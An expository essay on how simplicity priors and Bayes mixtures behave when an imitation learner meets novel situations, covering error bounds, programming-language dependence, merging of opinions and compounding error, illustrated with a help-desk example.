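# How simplicity priors behave when an imitation learner faces novel situations

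## Imitation as Bayesian prediction with a preference for short programs

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns to act by copying a person or policy (the demonstrator). At each step, the imitator estimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each available action, then picks its own action at random according to those probabilities. If the estimates are good, events should unfold much as they would if the demonstrator were acting.

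Many rules can fit the same record of past behaviour yet give different predictions for the next case, so an imitator needs some way to rank them. One well-studied method is a simplicity prior, which treats every rule as a computer program and gives shorter programs more initial weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) applied it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to a learner whose actions change what it sees next.

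### Histories, hypotheses and weights

At each time step, either the demonstrator or the imitator picks an action, and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, including who chose each action. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for every possible action after any history. The demonstrator follows a policy, and a hypothesis is a program that computes a policy the demonstrator might be following.

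Hypotheses give probabilities because demonstrators are often unpredictable even to themselves. Cohen and colleagues use the example of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She goes by feel, varies her choices on purpose, and could not write down the odds. The imitator only has to predict the agent, so it doesn't need to model the clients. If each feature for each client has a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, there are twelve probabilities to learn and 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. The general theory replaces this finite list with an infinite one that contains every program for computing a policy.

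The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while a typical string of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves the weight. If every string counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2^n strings of n bits would contribute a total weight of 1 for each length n. The usual solution is to use a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most 1.

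Coin flips give another way to see where these weights come from. Feed a general-purpose computer a random string of bits, and the chance of hitting on a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). Solomonoff's probability for a sequence x is the chance that such a computer produces output beginning with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, presents this as a compromise between two old maxims. Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, and Epicurus's principle is to keep every explanation that fits. The formula includes every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. If several programs make identical predictions, their weights add.

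Data change the weights by Bayes' rule. The imitator multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each action the demonstrator actually took, and then rescales so that the weights sum to 1:

posterior weight ∝ 2^(−length) × (product of the probabilities given to the demonstrator's actions).

The prediction for the next action is the Bayes mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions under their posterior weights.

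### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrator works at a help desk and either answers each message or forwards it to a colleague. The imitator has only three hypotheses, which are 3, 5 and 8 bits long, and has seen the demonstrator answer four messages, all on weekdays.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of four weekday answers | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: answers or forwards with equal chance | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2/11 |
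| Always answers | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 8/11 |
| Answers on weekdays, forwards at weekends | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 1/11 |

The coin flip's share of the total weight has fallen from about 78% at the start to 18%. If the fifth message arrives on a weekday, the mixture gives "answer" a probability of 1/11 + 8/11 + 1/11 = 10/11, where the first term is half of the coin flip's 2/11. If it arrives on a Saturday, the weekend rule no longer predicts "answer", and the probability drops to 9/11.

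More weekday messages would not help much with that Saturday. They would drive the probability of the coin-flip hypothesis toward zero, but the two longer hypotheses predict every weekday message equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 8 to 1. After a thousand weekdays, the chance of forwarding the first Saturday message is still about 1/9, entirely because the two programs differ in length by three bits.

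Now suppose the fifth message comes on a Saturday and the demonstrator forwards it. The probability of "always answers" falls to zero. The coin flip and the weekend rule become equally probable, because the weekend rule is five bits longer than the coin flip, and the coin flip has lost a factor of two on each of the five messages.

Only the demonstrator's choices should count as evidence in this calculation. Suppose the imitator handles the first Saturday message itself and draws "forward", which has probability 2/11. If it counted its own draw as evidence, "always answers" would fall from 8/11 to zero even though the demonstrator had done nothing. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a theory of agency around this rule. There, each hypothesis generates both sides of the interaction, but the weights change only in response to observations from the world,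 including any demonstrations. To act, the learner draws a hypothesis according to the posterior weights and then draws an action from it, which gives the same action probabilities as the mixture.

### What counts as a novel situation

In most of machine learning, novelty means a difference between the distribution of examples a system trains on and the distribution it meets in use. Earlier theorems about imitation depend on a version of this setup in which the learner goes through many separate episodes of the same length. The world resets after each episode, so a driving system that crashes starts the next one with an intact car. Errors can compound even within these episodes. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell showing that a predictor that errs at rate ε in the situations a demonstrator visits can have an error of up to T²ε when it acts for itself in episodes of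 T steps.

The general theory has no restarts and no line between training and use, only a history and a next step. Strictly, every step is unprecedented, because no history occurs twice. A more useful definition of an unprecedented event is a describable kind of situation, such as a weekend message, that has not yet occurred in the history. It may come at any step, and the imitator's own earlier actions may have caused it. Most unprecedented events are harmless. The first message from a customer with a seven-letter surname, for example, matters only if hypotheses with appreciable weight treat it differently.

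### Realizability, a fixed language and unlimited computation

The mathematics needs no assumption that the future resembles the past in any statistical sense. It does need the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses with a starting weight above zero, a condition known as realizability. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states it outright as an assumption about the source of the data. Its force comes from a single inequality. The mixture is a sum in which the demonstrator appears as one term, so for any sequence of actions,

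mixture probability ≥ (demonstrator's starting weight) × (demonstrator's probability).

The mixture always assigns the demonstrator's behavior at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the demonstrator's own program assigns it, and the length of that program limits the imitator's total error.

Without realizability, the imitator can predict badly. If the help-desk worker actually forwards messages on Mondays and answers all others, the first forwarded message eliminates both of the longer hypotheses and leaves the imitator flipping a coin from then on. The true source is much less likely to fall outside a list of all programs, and Cohen and colleagues regard requiring it to be on that list as no restriction in theory. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) counters that assuming a computable source is still a substantive claim about the world, and one that is hard to evaluate.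 Hutter partly answers this worry by arguing that the universal mixture does better than the usual mixtures over continuous parameters even when the source is not computable.

Program length also depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose before learning starts. Putting an interpreter in front of a program translates it from one general-purpose language to another, so the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in two such languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the language alters the error bounds for Solomonoff's predictor only by a constant. They know of no such theorem for AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward-seeking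 agent, and they describe choices of language that make it misbehave drastically.

But the constant can be arbitrarily large, as Sterkenburg (2016) points out in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, and there seems to be no principled way to pick out a most natural language. Suppose the language in the help desk example has a built-in command for the weekend rule, so that this rule needs 5 bits and "always answers" needs 8. The same four weekday messages now give "forward" a probability of 9/11 on the first Saturday, up from 2/11, and no amount of weekday evidence will reverse that.

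With enough data, the difference disappears with probability 1 if the data come from a source that both mixtures include. The 2016 paper describes any two such mixtures as asymptotically equivalent, without qualification. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter is more careful, noting that two of these predictors may never come to agree on some individual sequences. Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a language a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice, but in later writings he accepted it as an unavoidable, subjective piece of prior information. Cohen and colleagues likewise see no clear criteria for choosing a language.

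No computer, however fast, can run the full mixture. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal inductive logic. Suppose that some computable imitator eventually learned to predict every computable demonstrator. We could then build a demonstrator that, at each step, runs the imitator's program on the history so far and takes whichever of two actions the imitator assigns the lower probability (either will do in a tie). This demonstrator is computable because the imitator is. Yet the imitator never assigns the demonstrator's next action a probability above one half, so it never learns to predict the demonstrator, which contradicts the supposition.

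Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin found a partial workaround. They enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stall and never finish their output. A computer can list all of these programs, and it can approximate their mixture's probability for any given sequence from below, with estimates that never fall. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a ratio of rising numbers may go up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions cannot be approximated even from below. If they could, one could show the predictor ones until its rising estimate for another one passed a half, then insert a zero, and repeat forever. This would generate a computable sequence that the predictor mispredicted infinitely often, although its predictions must converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence. A computer can still produce estimates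 of a prediction that eventually settle on the right value, but there is no guarantee that each estimate is better than the last.

A designer can make the imitator computable by admitting only programs that run within a time limit, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. By Putnam's argument, some computable demonstrators are then impossible for the imitator to learn, so realizability becomes a stronger assumption.

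### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can argue that Solomonoff has solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. A tempting argument for Occam's razor is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity and provably converge on the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

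Sterkenburg's 2016 paper takes this argument apart, and I think successfully.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published a theorem in 2013 showing that two sets of predictors are the same. The first contains all the predictors that come from feeding coin flips to some universal machine. The second contains all the Bayes mixtures over the enlarged class of hypotheses, with any starting weights that a computer can approximate from below. A "preference for simplicity" in the argument therefore amounts to giving every hypothesis in that class some positive weight, and "essentially every case" means every case in which the source belongs to that class. As Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all," since the conclusion is that predictors which assume a computable source do well when the source is computable.

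The help desk example illustrates this. If the weights of the two longer rules are swapped, as they were in the second language, the imitator still learns whichever of the three rules is true once it has seen enough weekdays and weekends. Convergence requires a positive weight on the true rule, but doesn't depend on which rule counts as simple. Any prior also favours simplicity in some sense, because any set of weights corresponds to a code that gives shorter names to hypotheses with more weight.

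One defence of the preference for short programs derives it from a weaker-looking assumption. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang assumes only that our world is the output of a program chosen uniformly at random, and proves that the weighting towards short programs follows. This moves the assumption into the choice of machine and the uniform draw. Lang concedes that the dependence on a machine feels unnatural, and treats the picture more as a useful model of the world than as a literal account of it. Sterkenburg points out that a wide range of other computable distributions over programs would yield exactly the same class of predictors as the uniform one.

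Solomonoff defended the theory as a "gold standard", an ideal that practical methods approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of machine and some limit on resources. Every such method also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. This leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which is sensible but gets little of its support from the mathematics.

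A more modest reply seems to me the best one available to the defenders.

The simplicity prior can be defended as insurance against choosing the wrong prior. Lang explains that the prior based on description length gives each hypothesis at least some fixed fraction of the weight given by any rival prior whose weights a computer can approximate from below. Its guarantee on total error is therefore worse than the rival's by at most a constant. Hutter's claim that the universal prior predicts better than any other is defensible in roughly this sense. This defence does not require the world to be simple, and Sterkenburg's objection does not refute it. But it applies only to total error. Three bits are negligible over a long run of messages, yet they are enough to determine whether the help-desk imitator will probably answer or probably forward the first message that arrives on a Saturday.

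## What a bound on total prediction error guarantees

The guarantee on total error follows in a few lines from the inequality that gives realizability its force. Let x be a history, μ(x) the probability that the demonstrator's policy gives to the demonstrator's actions in that history, M(x) the probability that the Bayes mixture gives to the same actions, and w the demonstrator's starting weight. In these symbols the inequality is

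M(x) ≥ w × μ(x).

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this property dominance and regard it as the most important one a Bayes mixture has. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log (μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ log (1/w).

Under log loss, a predictor loses the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so it loses one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Log losses add up along a history because the probabilities multiply, so the left-hand side is the imitator's total log loss minus the total log loss of a predictor that used the demonstrator's own policy. This difference never exceeds log 1/w, however long the history. Under the simplicity prior, w is at least 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the demonstrator's shortest program, so the imitator's extra loss over all time is at most K(μ)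 bits.

Sterkenburg shows that the bound holds on every possible sequence and against every predictor in the mixture, whether or not any of them generated the data.

Suppose the help-desk worker follows the weekend rule. Rescaling the three starting weights to add up to 1 gives that rule a weight of 1/41, so the total extra loss can be at most log2 41 = 5.36 bits. A thousand weekday answers add 2.19 bits, 1.90 of them on the first four messages, while the coin-flip hypothesis still affects the predictions. The mixture gives a probability of 1/9 to the worker forwarding the first Saturday message, so when that happens it adds the other 3.17 bits. From then on the imitator predicts almost perfectly.

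### From whole histories to single steps

The usual measure of error at a single step is the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(μ/M) over the demonstrator's possible next actions, weighted by μ. Here μ and M are now the probabilities that the demonstrator and the mixture give to the next action. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

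Take a history of two actions, a and then b. Writing μ(b|a) for the probability of b after a,

ln (μ(ab) / M(ab)) = ln (μ(a) / M(a)) + ln (μ(b|a) / M(b|a)).

Now average both sides over what the demonstrator would do. The first term on the right becomes the KL divergence at step one. For the second term, hold a fixed and average over b, which gives the KL divergence at step two after a, and then average over a. Repeating this for n steps gives the chain rule:

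KL divergence over whole histories = sum over steps of the expected KL divergence at each step.

No history has a value of ln (μ(x)/M(x)) above ln 1/w, so the average on the left cannot exceed ln 1/w either. The sum on the right never falls as n grows, and it stays under the same ceiling for every n. Hence

sum over all t of E[KL divergence at step t] ≤ ln (1/w) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The expectation E is over histories that the demonstrator generates, which will matter once the imitator acts on its own. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the split into one-step errors as the key point of the argument. A step in the paper is a whole block of bits, so an action can be as large as a paragraph.

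The bound also applies to other measures of error. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, list two that never exceed the total KL divergence in nats. One is the total squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, which Solomonoff used in his original 1978 theorem. The other is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

### The numbers for a 1,000-bit demonstrator

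If the demonstrator's shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total error is at most 1,000 × 0.693 = 693 nats. Each step with an error of at least 0.1 nat adds at least 0.1 nat to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 6,931. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its middle column shows what an error of each size means when the demonstrator is certain to take one action.

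| Error at a step | Probability the imitator gives to the right action | Largest expected number of steps with at least this error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 37% | 693 |
| 0.1 nat | 90% | 6,931 |
| 0.01 nat | 99% | 69,314 |

These limits are the same whether the learner runs for a week or a thousand years. Over a million steps, the expected error averages at most 0.0007 nats per step. The limits apply to expected values, so a single run can exceed them, but by Markov's inequality the chance of reaching ten times the limit in any given row is at most one in ten.

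If the demonstrator never acts at random, the probabilities that the imitator gives to wrong actions also add up to at most 693, because 1 − p is never more than ln 1/p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct action. An imitator that drew a guess from its predictions before each action would therefore guess wrong at most 693 times on average, no matter how many actions the demonstrator took.

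No general argument can give a much smaller bound. A demonstrator's program could store a table of 1,000 arbitrary yes-or-no choices and read them out in order. Averaged over all such tables, any predictor loses at least one bit per choice, or 693 nats in total. Having more actions available does not improve the worst case, as Chernov and colleagues point out, because the demonstrator may use only two of them.

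The 1,000-bit figure also depends on the programming language. If the shortest program for the same demonstrator needs 10,000 more bits in another language, the limit rises to about 7,625 nats.

### Why the data need not be independent

The proof above used only the facts that the mixture contains the demonstrator as one of its terms and that the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. Both facts hold even for a demonstrator who reacts to a message from last year, works differently in summer, or changes habits overnight. The proof therefore doesn't need examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), as many theorems about learning do.

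A sudden change does increase K(μ), because a program for a worker who switches from one rule to another has to contain both rules and something that determines when the switch happens. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this to David Hume's objection that induction presupposes a uniform nature. Instead of uniformity, the theorem assumes that a single program of finite length describes both the demonstrator's past and future. This assumption is weaker than i.i.d. sampling and gives a weaker guarantee. Chernov and colleagues note that for i.i.d. data, accuracy after n observations typically improves in proportion to 1/√n, while the universal mixture permits no useful statement of that kind about a particular step.

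### Taking the inputs as given

An imitator of a help-desk worker could predict both the customers' messages and the worker's replies, or it could take the messages as given and predict only the replies. In the first case, the program whose length K(μ) measures has to model the customers as well as the worker. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic probability distribution over film files is probably very complex.

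They also prove that the difference can be infinite, even for the simplest possible rule, which labels every input 0. On some sequences of inputs, the label errors of a predictor of the whole stream tend to zero but add up to infinity. A predictor that takes the inputs as given has total label error of at most k ln 2 plus a constant on every sequence of inputs, where k is the length of the rule's program. No program generates the sequences that cause infinite error, and a computable random source would produce them with probability zero. An imitator can still avoid the problem by predicting only actions. The policies in Cohen and colleagues' theory assign probabilities only to actions, so the finite bound is the relevant one for them.

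Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a version of the bound for labels that may be random. Each input is a string of bits, each label is yes or no, and a program μ reads the input and computes the probability of "yes". The hypotheses are all programs of exactly T bits, with equal starting weights of 2^(−T). The prior still favors simplicity because of what the paper calls "garbage bits". If a program needs only C bits, the remaining T − C bits can take any values, so 2^(T−C) of the programs behave identically and have a total weight of 2^(−C).

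Write C(μ) for the length of the shortest program for μ on this machine. As long as C(μ) is at most T, the bound for any number of inputs is

total cross-entropy ≤ C(μ) + total entropy of μ's labels.

Cross-entropy is the imitator's expected log loss in bits, and entropy is the loss that even someone who knew μ could not avoid. Their difference is the total KL divergence, which is at most C(μ) bits. Bushnaq makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. If a classifier sees only animals photographed outdoors for years and then only animals photographed indoors, its total KL divergence over both periods is still at most C(μ) bits.

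### Programs with limited time and memory

The bound changes when every hypothesis has to run within a fixed time and memory, because μ itself may need more of either. Bushnaq then compares the imitator with any program μ* that does fit within the limits:

total cross-entropy ≤ C(μ*) + total entropy of μ's labels + total KL divergence of μ* from μ.

The last term, which is new, is the error that μ* makes as an approximation of μ, summed over every input. Suppose a 200-bit program has an average error of 0.01 bits per input and a 1,000-bit program has an average error of 0.001. Setting aside the unavoidable entropy, the bound after 10,000 inputs is 300 bits with the short program and 1,010 with the long one. After 100,000 inputs, it is 1,200 bits with the short program and 1,100 with the long one. The theorem holds for every μ* at once, so the lowest bound applies.

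This guarantee is considerably weaker. An approximation that is off by 0.001 bits per input adds 1,000 bits for every million inputs, so the total grows without limit. A change in the inputs can also still do harm, even without an i.i.d. assumption. A program that recognises cows partly by the grass around them may be an excellent approximation outdoors and a poor one in a barn, which would make the extra term larger. Bushnaq observes that people predict many real-world processes well with feasible amounts of computation, but says the reason is unclear.

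The choice of machine matters slightly more than before. Besides the usual constant, switching to another machine increases the memory needed by a constant factor and raises the time limit from t to the order of t log t.

A real system may also fail to compute the mixture accurately, even if the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses. Li and Teng study a predictor whose KL divergence from the mixture, over entire sequences, is at most η bits. They prove that its total error for a demonstrator with starting weight w is at most

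1.58 × (log2 (1/w) + η/w) bits.

Dividing η by w can make the limit very large. For a demonstrator with a starting weight of 2^(−20) and an η of only 0.001 bits, the limit is about 1,690 bits, compared with 20 for the exact mixture. Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable, up to a constant factor. They take a history that a particular demonstrator always produces but that has a tiny probability q under the mixture, and replace the next N predictions after it with coin flips. This adds at most qN bits on average under the mixture, because the history is so rare, but that demonstrator encounters every coin flip. A predictor can therefore do badly on a rare demonstrator even though its expected extra squared error is only of order η when the demonstrator is drawn at random from the prior.

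### Convergence and merging of opinions

The total error bound compares predictions one step ahead. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions of the entire future. It shows that two forecasters who start with different beliefs and watch the same data will converge in their forecasts if their initial beliefs satisfy a condition called absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe this condition in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* as agreeing on which events are possible.

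The condition can run in one direction only. In the form that QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents, it is enough that the imitator gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the demonstrator. Dominance supplies this immediately, because an event with probability p under the demonstrator has probability at least w × p under the mixture. It follows that, with probability 1 on data from the demonstrator,

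the largest gap between M(A | history) and μ(A | history), over all events A, tends to zero.

The event A can concern any stretch of the future, however long, such as "the worker will forward a weekday message at some point." Agreement about the next message alone would not guarantee agreement about this event, since a tiny chance each day can add up to near certainty over a lifetime.

Convergence with probability 1, however, doesn't limit how long the errors take to become small or how large their sum grows. If the error at step t were 1/t, it would tend to zero, but the sum would eventually exceed any limit, including 693 nats. A finite expected total rules this out. It also implies that the one-step predictions converge with probability 1, because a random sum of non-negative terms with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, and the terms of a finite sum must tend to zero.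 Convergence can still fail on a set of sequences with probability zero. Chernov and colleagues mention that the universal mixture can keep oscillating around the true probabilities even on some sequences that are random under the standard algorithmic definition.

An example from Bauwens and Kuznetsov shows why it matters that the total error is finite. Two people estimate the chance that the sun will one day fail to rise, and one of them also receives extra data each day from a black box. With suitably chosen data, that person's estimated chance that the sun will fail to rise the next morning tends to zero, but the daily estimates add up to infinity, so the predicted chance that the sun will keep rising forever is zero. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not rule this out, because it requires absolute continuity, which cannot be assumed when no computable source generates the data.

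### Errors still to come after training

A bound on lifetime error is of limited interest to someone about to use an imitator that has already learned from a long record, because it includes errors already made. The dominance argument also works from any later point, with the current posterior weights as the starting weights. The extra log loss from then on is at most log (1 / the demonstrator's current posterior weight). After a thousand weekdays at the help desk, the weekend rule has a posterior weight of 1/9, so the remaining extra loss is at most log2 9 = 3.17 bits, all of which occurs on the first Saturday.

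For the universal mixture nobody can compute that posterior weight, so Chernov and colleagues look for limits in terms of description length. Let x be the record so far, ℓ its length, and y any continuation. Their first theorem is

log2 (μ(y|x) / M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ|x) + K(ℓ) + constant.

Here K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the demonstrator's policy when it receives the record x as input. The constant depends on the programming language but not on μ, x or y. Averaging over the futures that the demonstrator might generate gives

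sum over t > ℓ of E[error at step t | x] ≤ (K(μ|x) + K(ℓ)) ln 2 + constant,

for KL divergence and for the smaller measures of error.

Their main example is a source that shows the same picture repeatedly. A random picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256^3 possible colours per pixel, has a description length of about 6.3 million bits, so the ordinary bound on total error is similarly large. Yet any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Once the record x contains the picture, a very short program can reproduce the source by copying the picture from x. The description length of the source given the record, K(μ|x), is therefore a small constant, and so is the bound on all future error.

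The same reasoning applies to the 1,000-bit demonstrator. Suppose a record of about a million steps reveals all but 50 bits of its policy. For most lengths near a million, K(ℓ) is roughly 20 to 40 bits, so the limit on future error is about 49 to 62 nats plus the constant, compared with 693 nats at the start.

Chernov and colleagues show that the K(ℓ) term can reflect actual prediction error and is not just an accident of the proof. Consider a worker who answers exactly ℓ messages and forwards everything afterwards. Given the record of ℓ answers, the policy has a short description, "forward everything after this record", so K(μ|x) is a constant. But nothing in the record marks this length as special to the imitator. The mixture gives "forward" a probability of no more than about 2^(−K(ℓ)), so the next message brings an error of at least K(ℓ) ln 2, up to a constant.

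For more ordinary demonstrators the term is a nuisance, because it tends to grow as the record gets longer. A second theorem removes it:

sum over t > ℓ of E[error at step t | x] ≤ (K*(μ|x) + K(⌈d(x)⌉)) ln 2 + constant.

K* counts only programs that would produce the same policy from any continuation of the record, so these programs cannot use information from where the record stops. K* never increases as the record grows. The other term depends on d(x) = log2 (M(x)/μ(x)), rounded up to a whole number, which measures how untypical the record is of the demonstrator. On typical records, the whole bound stays below a fixed limit. One example is a source that endlessly repeats n zeros followed by a one. After a single repetition, the first theorem gives a bound of order K(n), and the second gives a much smaller bound of order K(K(n)).

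The original bound on total error averages over all the histories the demonstrator might produce, so a history with a tiny probability contributes very little to it, even if the imitator predicts terribly afterwards. An imitator that starts from an untypical record can therefore make large errors without violating the bound. Chernov and colleagues prove that for any computable demonstrator that never rules out an action, there are records after which the error at the next step alone is at least K(ℓ)/3, up to a constant, so no fixed multiple of K(μ) limits the future error after every record.

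For a trained imitator, the size of the bound depends on what the record contains about the demonstrator. Rathmanner and Hutter note that if the future is vastly different from the past, K(μ|x) stays almost as high as K(μ). Even a very long record can leave out the part of the policy needed in the next situation.

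## When errors fall, what they cost, and whose histories are counted

The limit of 693 nats for a 1,000-bit demonstrator applies to the sum of all errors, which could come in the first hour or centuries later. For one very regular kind of record, Hutter worked out how the imitator's remaining doubt varies from step to step. Suppose the help-desk worker has answered all n messages so far. The universal mixture's probability that the worker will forward the next one is

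M(forward | n answers) ≈ 2^(−K(n)),

where K(n) is the description length of the number n, and the two sides differ by at most a constant factor.

A short argument confirms this. The program "answer n messages, then forward" takes K(n) bits plus a fixed number for its instructions, so the mixture gives that sequence a probability of at least about 2^(−K(n)). The probability can't be much higher, because we can recover n from any program that produces the sequence by running it and counting the answers. The coding theorem, a basic result in algorithmic information theory, limits the combined weight of all such programs to a constant multiple of 2^(−K(n)). To get the probability of forwarding after n answers, we divide by the probability of n answers. This changes the result by at most a constant factor, because the short program "always answer" keeps the probability of n answers above a fixed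 level.

The description length K(n) rises and falls unevenly as n grows. Take n = 2^20 = 1,048,576. If it takes 9 bits to describe the number 20 and 4 more to encode "raise 2 to this power", K(n) is 13 and the imitator's doubt is about 1 in 8,000. A patternless number of similar size needs the same 9 bits for its length and another 20 for its binary digits, so K(n) is 29 and the doubt is about 1 in 500 million. The exact figures depend on the programming language and the unknown constant, but the gap is real, and Hutter contrasts day 2^20 with a comparable random day.

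Hutter calls the simple values "magic" numbers and partly defends them, noting that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000 and that many natural processes follow simple sequences such as the powers of two. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the doubt after 1,000,000 identical observations is almost negligible, though higher than after 982,093. They also point out that people rarely know exactly how many observations they have made, and that averaging over the possible values of n would smooth out the peaks. This argument applies to ravens and sunrises, but not to an imitator with a complete record, which gives n exactly.

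There cannot be many peaks. The values of 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1, so at most 8,192 values of n can have a description length of 13 bits or less. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) uses similar counting to argue that the moments when an outside agent might want to interfere with predictions must eventually become rare. But Wyeth concedes that description length grows very slowly, so such interference could affect predictions for many years.

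For less regular records, only the lower limit in Hutter's result is useful. The probability of a wrong prediction is still at least about 2^(−K(n)), but the upper limit is multiplied by 2^(2L), where L is the length of the shortest program that produces the record. With L = 1,000, the upper limit is useless until n takes more than 2,000 bits to describe, and no real record will be long enough for that.

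### When one action is enough

Log loss depends on the probability the imitator assigns to an action, not on the action's consequences. Sending a customer the wrong greeting and deleting the customer database add the same loss if the imitator gives them the same probability.

Suppose the demonstrator would never take a certain action in the current situation, and the imitator gives it probability p. That leaves 1 − p for the actions the demonstrator might take. If the imitator divides this remainder in the right proportions, each of those actions gets 1 − p times its true probability, so the KL divergence at this step is −ln(1 − p). Any other division makes the divergence larger. The table shows how many times the imitator could repeat the same error within a total of 693 nats.

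| Probability of the action at each step | Error per step | Steps before the total reaches 693 nats | Expected number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 nats | 68,968 | 690 |
| 50% | 0.693 nats | 1,000 | 500 |
| 99% | 4.61 nats | 150 | 149 |

Since −ln(1 − p) is at least p, the last column can't exceed 693 for any pattern of errors. The limit of 693 wrong guesses therefore holds for all 1,000-bit demonstrators, not just those that never act at random, as long as we count only actions the demonstrator would never take.

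One such action may be enough for a disaster, and a tiny part of the total error can make one likely. If the imitator gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, its error adds up to about 1 nat, but it has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once.

The bound is reassuring only when very little error remains. If the expected remaining error is below 0.01 nats, the chance of ever drawing a never-demonstrated action is below 1%. The dominance argument guarantees this once hypotheses that agree with the demonstrator in every situation hold about 99% of the posterior weight. After a thousand weekdays at the help desk, the weekend rule still holds only a ninth of the posterior weight.

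### Compounding error

These figures are all averages over histories the demonstrator generates. When the imitator acts on its own, it generates the histories instead, and a small mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator would never have gone, as when a self-driving car drifts slowly off the road.

Ross and Bagnell's limit of T²ε comes from counting the mistakes that can follow the first one. If an imitator errs with probability ε at each step on the demonstrator's histories, it makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most ε. If it can't recover, it may err at every remaining step. Over an episode of T steps, this adds up to at most εT(T + 1)/2 expected mistakes. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, an imitator that averages 0.1 mistakes per episode on the demonstrator's histories could average about 50 on its own histories. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation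 Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor, and attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth is often avoidable. Behaviour cloning means fitting a policy to a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. Earlier analyses scored the fit by the average rate of wrong guesses per step, while log loss scores the probability of the whole history. If the demonstrator never acts at random, the imitator's chance of departing from the demonstrator at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting, because their histories are identical until the first departure.

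Their theorem covers a finite list of N policies that includes the demonstrator. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. The length of the episode appears only through R. For a list of 2^1000 policies and δ = 0.01, about 559,000 episodes are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of R. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and to play the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards rescaled to a fixed maximum, the shortfall stayed level as the robot's episodes got longer, and it shrank slightly in the game.

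The result depends on ln N staying fixed as episodes get longer. It does when one rule governs every step, as with a demonstrator that runs a fixed 1,000-bit program. If the demonstrator may follow an unrelated rule at each step, ln N grows with T, and the quadratic growth returns when there is a reward at every step.

The same reasoning works without episodes. If the demonstrator never acts at random, the probability that the imitator ever departs from it is at most the expected remaining error, in nats, on the demonstrator's own histories. An expected error of 0.01 nats therefore limits this probability to 1%, while 693 nats gives no limit because the bound is above 100%. The bound no longer applies after the first departure.

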